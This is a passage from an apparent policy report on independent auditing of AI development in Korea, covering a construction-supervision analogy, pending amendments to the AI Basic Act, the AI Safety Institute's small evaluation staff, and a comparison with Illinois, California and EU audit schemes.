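In *Enhancing AI Industry Stability and Mitigating Threats*, a white paper dated 8 July 2024, Han, Kim and colleagues argue for independent institutions to supervise AI. The paper begins with the uncertainty and unreliability of AI technology and uses the relationship between contractors and supervisors in construction as its model. It then describes the institutions' responsibilities and recommends policies. It is a private proposal, and the AI Basic Act does not put it into effect.

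The comparison with construction is useful because some faults in both building work and AI training are hard to detect once the work is done. A supervisor has to inspect the steel bars in a column before workers pour the concrete, since afterwards the column looks the same with or without them. Similarly, once a company has trained a model, it is hard to tell from the model's answers whether a data filter ran properly.

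An AI supervisor could therefore require developers to stop for inspection at a few fixed points. Suppose a developer says it has removed instructions for growing pathogens from 10 million biology documents, but its filter missed 10,000 documents containing them, or 0.1% of the collection. A supervisor who reads 3,000 documents at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the filter missed, provided the supervisor recognises it. The developer can then repair the filter before training. If the error were found a year later, the developer might have to train the model again.

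The supervisor could stop work again before staff use the model internally, to check its permissions and network connections. A final inspection before release would catch the untested checkpoint in the earlier example in time to run the missing tests.

Korean construction supervisors can order builders to stop or redo faulty work. If AI supervisors had the same power, they could do much more than the auditors in Illinois, whose reports do not stop a release. But the power would also be easy to misuse. A cautious supervisor might delay a security repair, and a company under pressure to launch would have a strong reason to find a more lenient one.

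Someone would also have to hire the supervisor. A public agency that orders a building or an IT system is separate from the builder and has its own interest in good work, but a frontier developer usually builds a model for itself. Korean housing law offers a possible solution. When a private company builds a large apartment complex, the local authority that approved the project appoints the supervisor, and the company deposits the fee with the authority. An AI regulator could appoint supervisors and collect their fees in the same way, with much the same benefit as assigning auditors had in Gujarat.

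The comparison is weaker on standards. A construction supervisor checks the steel against drawings and a building code, and engineers know roughly how much load a column will bear. No similar code specifies which training data and methods produce a safe model. AI supervisors could check facts, such as whether a filter ran, but would often have to use judgement to decide whether it was good enough.

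Development is also less orderly than construction. A frontier developer may run hundreds of small experiments, abandon most of them and combine the results of several teams. Stopping every experiment for inspection would be impractical. A law could instead apply only to training runs above a certain size and to models that staff use with wide permissions. Developers might then divide their work to stay below the limit.

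Three inspections of three working days each would delay every major release by up to nine working days, unless the supervisor worked alongside the staff. A permanent presence would shorten the delay but carry the same risk of overfamiliarity as California's AB 1.

Korea's experience shows that supervision can fail even when the standards are clear. In April 2023, part of an underground car park collapsed at an apartment site in Incheon. The land ministry found that steel reinforcement was missing and blamed failures in design, construction and supervision. The government then checked 91 housing complexes built for the state housing corporation and found missing steel in 15. These figures are a good reason to recheck supervisors' work, although they do not measure how many faults supervisors prevented elsewhere.

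The strongest version of the proposal would therefore be fairly narrow. Supervisors would check a short list of facts while the developer can still correct mistakes, and a second team would repeat some of the checks.

### Bills and other Korean proposals

Korean legislators introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). None of the bills it describes would require an outside supervisor during development.

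A bill from Kim Sung-won and nine other legislators comes closest. It would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. A later audit law could apply to the designated models, which might work better than using a computing threshold. Another bill would require public bodies to complete a security review before using AI. The review would cover how a body uses a system, because the same system may be safe in one office and dangerous in another. It would not normally cover the developer's training records.

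The communications regulator is planning a separate law to protect users of AI services. An outline presented on 30 November 2026 would give companies duties from the design stage, such as not designing chatbots to make users emotionally dependent. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장* (서, 2026) reports that industry would write detailed codes, and the government would approve them and evaluate how companies protect users. Fines for some breaches would depend on turnover, so they could be far larger than those in the AI Basic Act.

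At the same event, a senior prosecutor, Shin Hye-jin, called for a legal duty to keep the technical documents and logs needed for criminal investigations. Such records would help auditors too. Companies objected to overlapping rules, and a lawyer for the AI company Wrtn suggested trying voluntary rules first.

Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, has proposed licensing people instead. 정 (2026), in *연구개발자엔 면허증, AI엔 번호판…'행동하는 AI' 시대 제도 혁신 필요*, reports that AI researchers and developers would hold licences of different grades, and AI that acts autonomously would carry an identifier, like a car's number plate. Yoon argued that pre-release reviews alone cannot control the risks of autonomous behaviour. A licence can show that an engineer knows the rules, but the engineer may still release the wrong checkpoint. An identifier could help investigators trace an AI agent to its operator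 after an accident, which a development audit would not do.

### Whether Korea has enough people

Korea's AI Safety Institute, the public body that tests advanced models, has only six technical evaluators. The seventh person in its evaluation office works on law and standards. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reports these figures from material that legislator Lee Jeong-heon obtained from the ministry and the institute. The United States has 34 people in comparable work and plans for 80, while Japan has 31 and wants 60 by the end of the year. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff.

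Lee's office puts the Korean institute's 2026 budget at 8.9 billion won. Britain spends about 121.6 billion won, nearly 14 times as much. The Korean institute has five servers with the chips needed to run large models, two of them rented, which Lee's office considers too few to properly test the largest models. Lee is campaigning for a larger and legally independent institute, and the comparison supports that campaign, but the staff count is hard to dispute.

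The evaluators test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether users can get around the models' safeguards. Auditing developers would be additional work. If one full audit took five person-years, as roughly estimated earlier, six people could finish about one a year, with little time left for anything else.

The institute is part of a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Lee wants to amend the AI Basic Act to give the safety institute its own budget and control over hiring, which would help it recruit specialists and protect its findings from pressure by the parent body. It would still not be fully independent of the government, which also promotes the Korean AI industry.

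Its director, Kim Myung-joo, hopes that Korea could one day evaluate AI for the United States and China if neither trusts the other to do it. In *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026), Kim calls this scenario optimistic. Neutrality alone would not qualify six evaluators for this work, and Kim accepts that Korea would first need stronger AI technology and evaluation skills.

Private companies could supply some of the missing staff. Selectstar, for example, tests AI services that businesses already use, looking for faults such as a chatbot wrongly telling a customer that a loan is available, as 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ “대출 된다”는 AI 오답 잡는다…셀렉트스타의 'AI 안전검사' 현장* describes. Its testers know how to make a product fail, which is useful to an audit team, but they would need to learn to trace a fault through training records.

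Gamri auditors have roughly the opposite strengths. They know how to trace a requirement through a contractor's documents and confirm that somebody has corrected a fault. Most would need specialist help to judge a biology test or spot a suspicious change in a model's weights. A mixed team would probably be ready sooner than a new profession.

ThinkforBL, the company behind a private qualification for trustworthy AI called CTAP, sells training for AI trustworthiness specialists and a tool for finding bias in data, according to 정 (2026), in *박지환 씽크포비엘 대표 “AI 신뢰성, 통제·책임 거버넌스 구축이 핵심”*. Its chief executive, Park Ji-hwan, says that Korea has no training programme for these specialists with a proper curriculum, practical exercises and assessment. This may be true, but the company would profit if employers or the state began to expect the qualification. Before relying on CTAP, a regulator should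 find out how well its holders detect faults that an examiner has planted in real development records.

### Korea beside the other schemes

The Korean arrangements differ so much that each needs its own row in the comparison, which omits the 2024 white paper because it is only a proposal and its model could take several forms.

| Scheme | Object checked | Compulsion | Verifier | Access | Consequence |
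|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: Article 30 and CAT | A product or an organisation's governance of AI | Voluntary, but companies must try to get high-impact AI checked | TTA or another certifier | Evidence the applicant provides | Certificate and priority in public purchasing of high-impact AI |
| Korea: Articles 32, 34 and 40 | A company's management of AI risks | Compulsory for the systems covered | The company itself, or the ministry if it suspects a breach | The ministry can demand data and inspect records on site | Corrective order, with a fine of up to 30 million won for disobeying it |
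| Korea: gamri | A public IT project under way | Compulsory for larger and some smaller projects | A registered firm hired by the public client | Project documents and the system as it develops | The contractor must correct faults |
| Illinois | Compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, and internal controls | Compulsory every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | An independent auditor the developer chooses | All materials reasonably necessary | Public summary; the state can sue over breaches |
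| California's IVOs | AI systems and models | Voluntary | A private body approved by the state | Largely what the developer agrees to provide | No automatic legal effect |
| EU: high-risk AI | The system, its documentation and quality management | Compulsory, with the main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | A notified body can examine data and, if necessary, the model | The provider cannot sell a system that needs an outside certificate without one |
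| EU: general-purpose models | The model and its systemic risks | Duties are compulsory; the code of practice is voluntary | The developer, plus outside evaluators under the code | Model access for evaluators; wider powers for the Commission | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
| AALs | One system at the lowest level, the whole company at the highest two | Proposal | Independent auditors | From limited queries to continuous monitoring | A report stating how much confidence the conclusion deserves |

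Korea uses government purchasing more directly than the other schemes in the table. No law requires a certificate, but having one can help a company win public business. The law that created California's IVOs includes no comparable preference, so they have to find willing customers without one. Korea's Article 30 also lets the ministry pay for small firms' checks, which partly addresses the objection that audits favour large companies.

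Gamri has two advantages over the Illinois audits. The auditor sees the work before the contractor finishes it, and the client pays for the audit. But gamri works this way because a public agency has ordered a particular system, and it doesn't cover private development of the general models that many such systems depend on.

Illinois goes further than Korea because it has an outside auditor examine frontier developers and lets customers see at least part of the conclusions. In Korea, a developer above the same computing threshold sends its own findings to the ministry.

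The EU has stronger sanctions, whereas a Korean company that fails certification can still sell high-impact AI. But most European providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so for hiring or loan software the two laws differ less in practice than people commonly think.

The AALs would help readers understand the Korean certificates. Gyeonggi's certificate and a certificate for a medical device may both carry the CAT mark, but a buyer cannot tell from the mark how many records TTA examined or whether it repeated any tests. TTA could publish this information with each certificate without waiting for a new law.

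A larger reform could build on Article 32, under which the ministry already receives developers' accounts of how they manage risk. The ministry could have an independent team check a random sample of the factual claims in those accounts against the original logs. Korea would need more evaluators. It would probably also need to amend the Act, because the ministry can currently investigate only when it suspects a violation.
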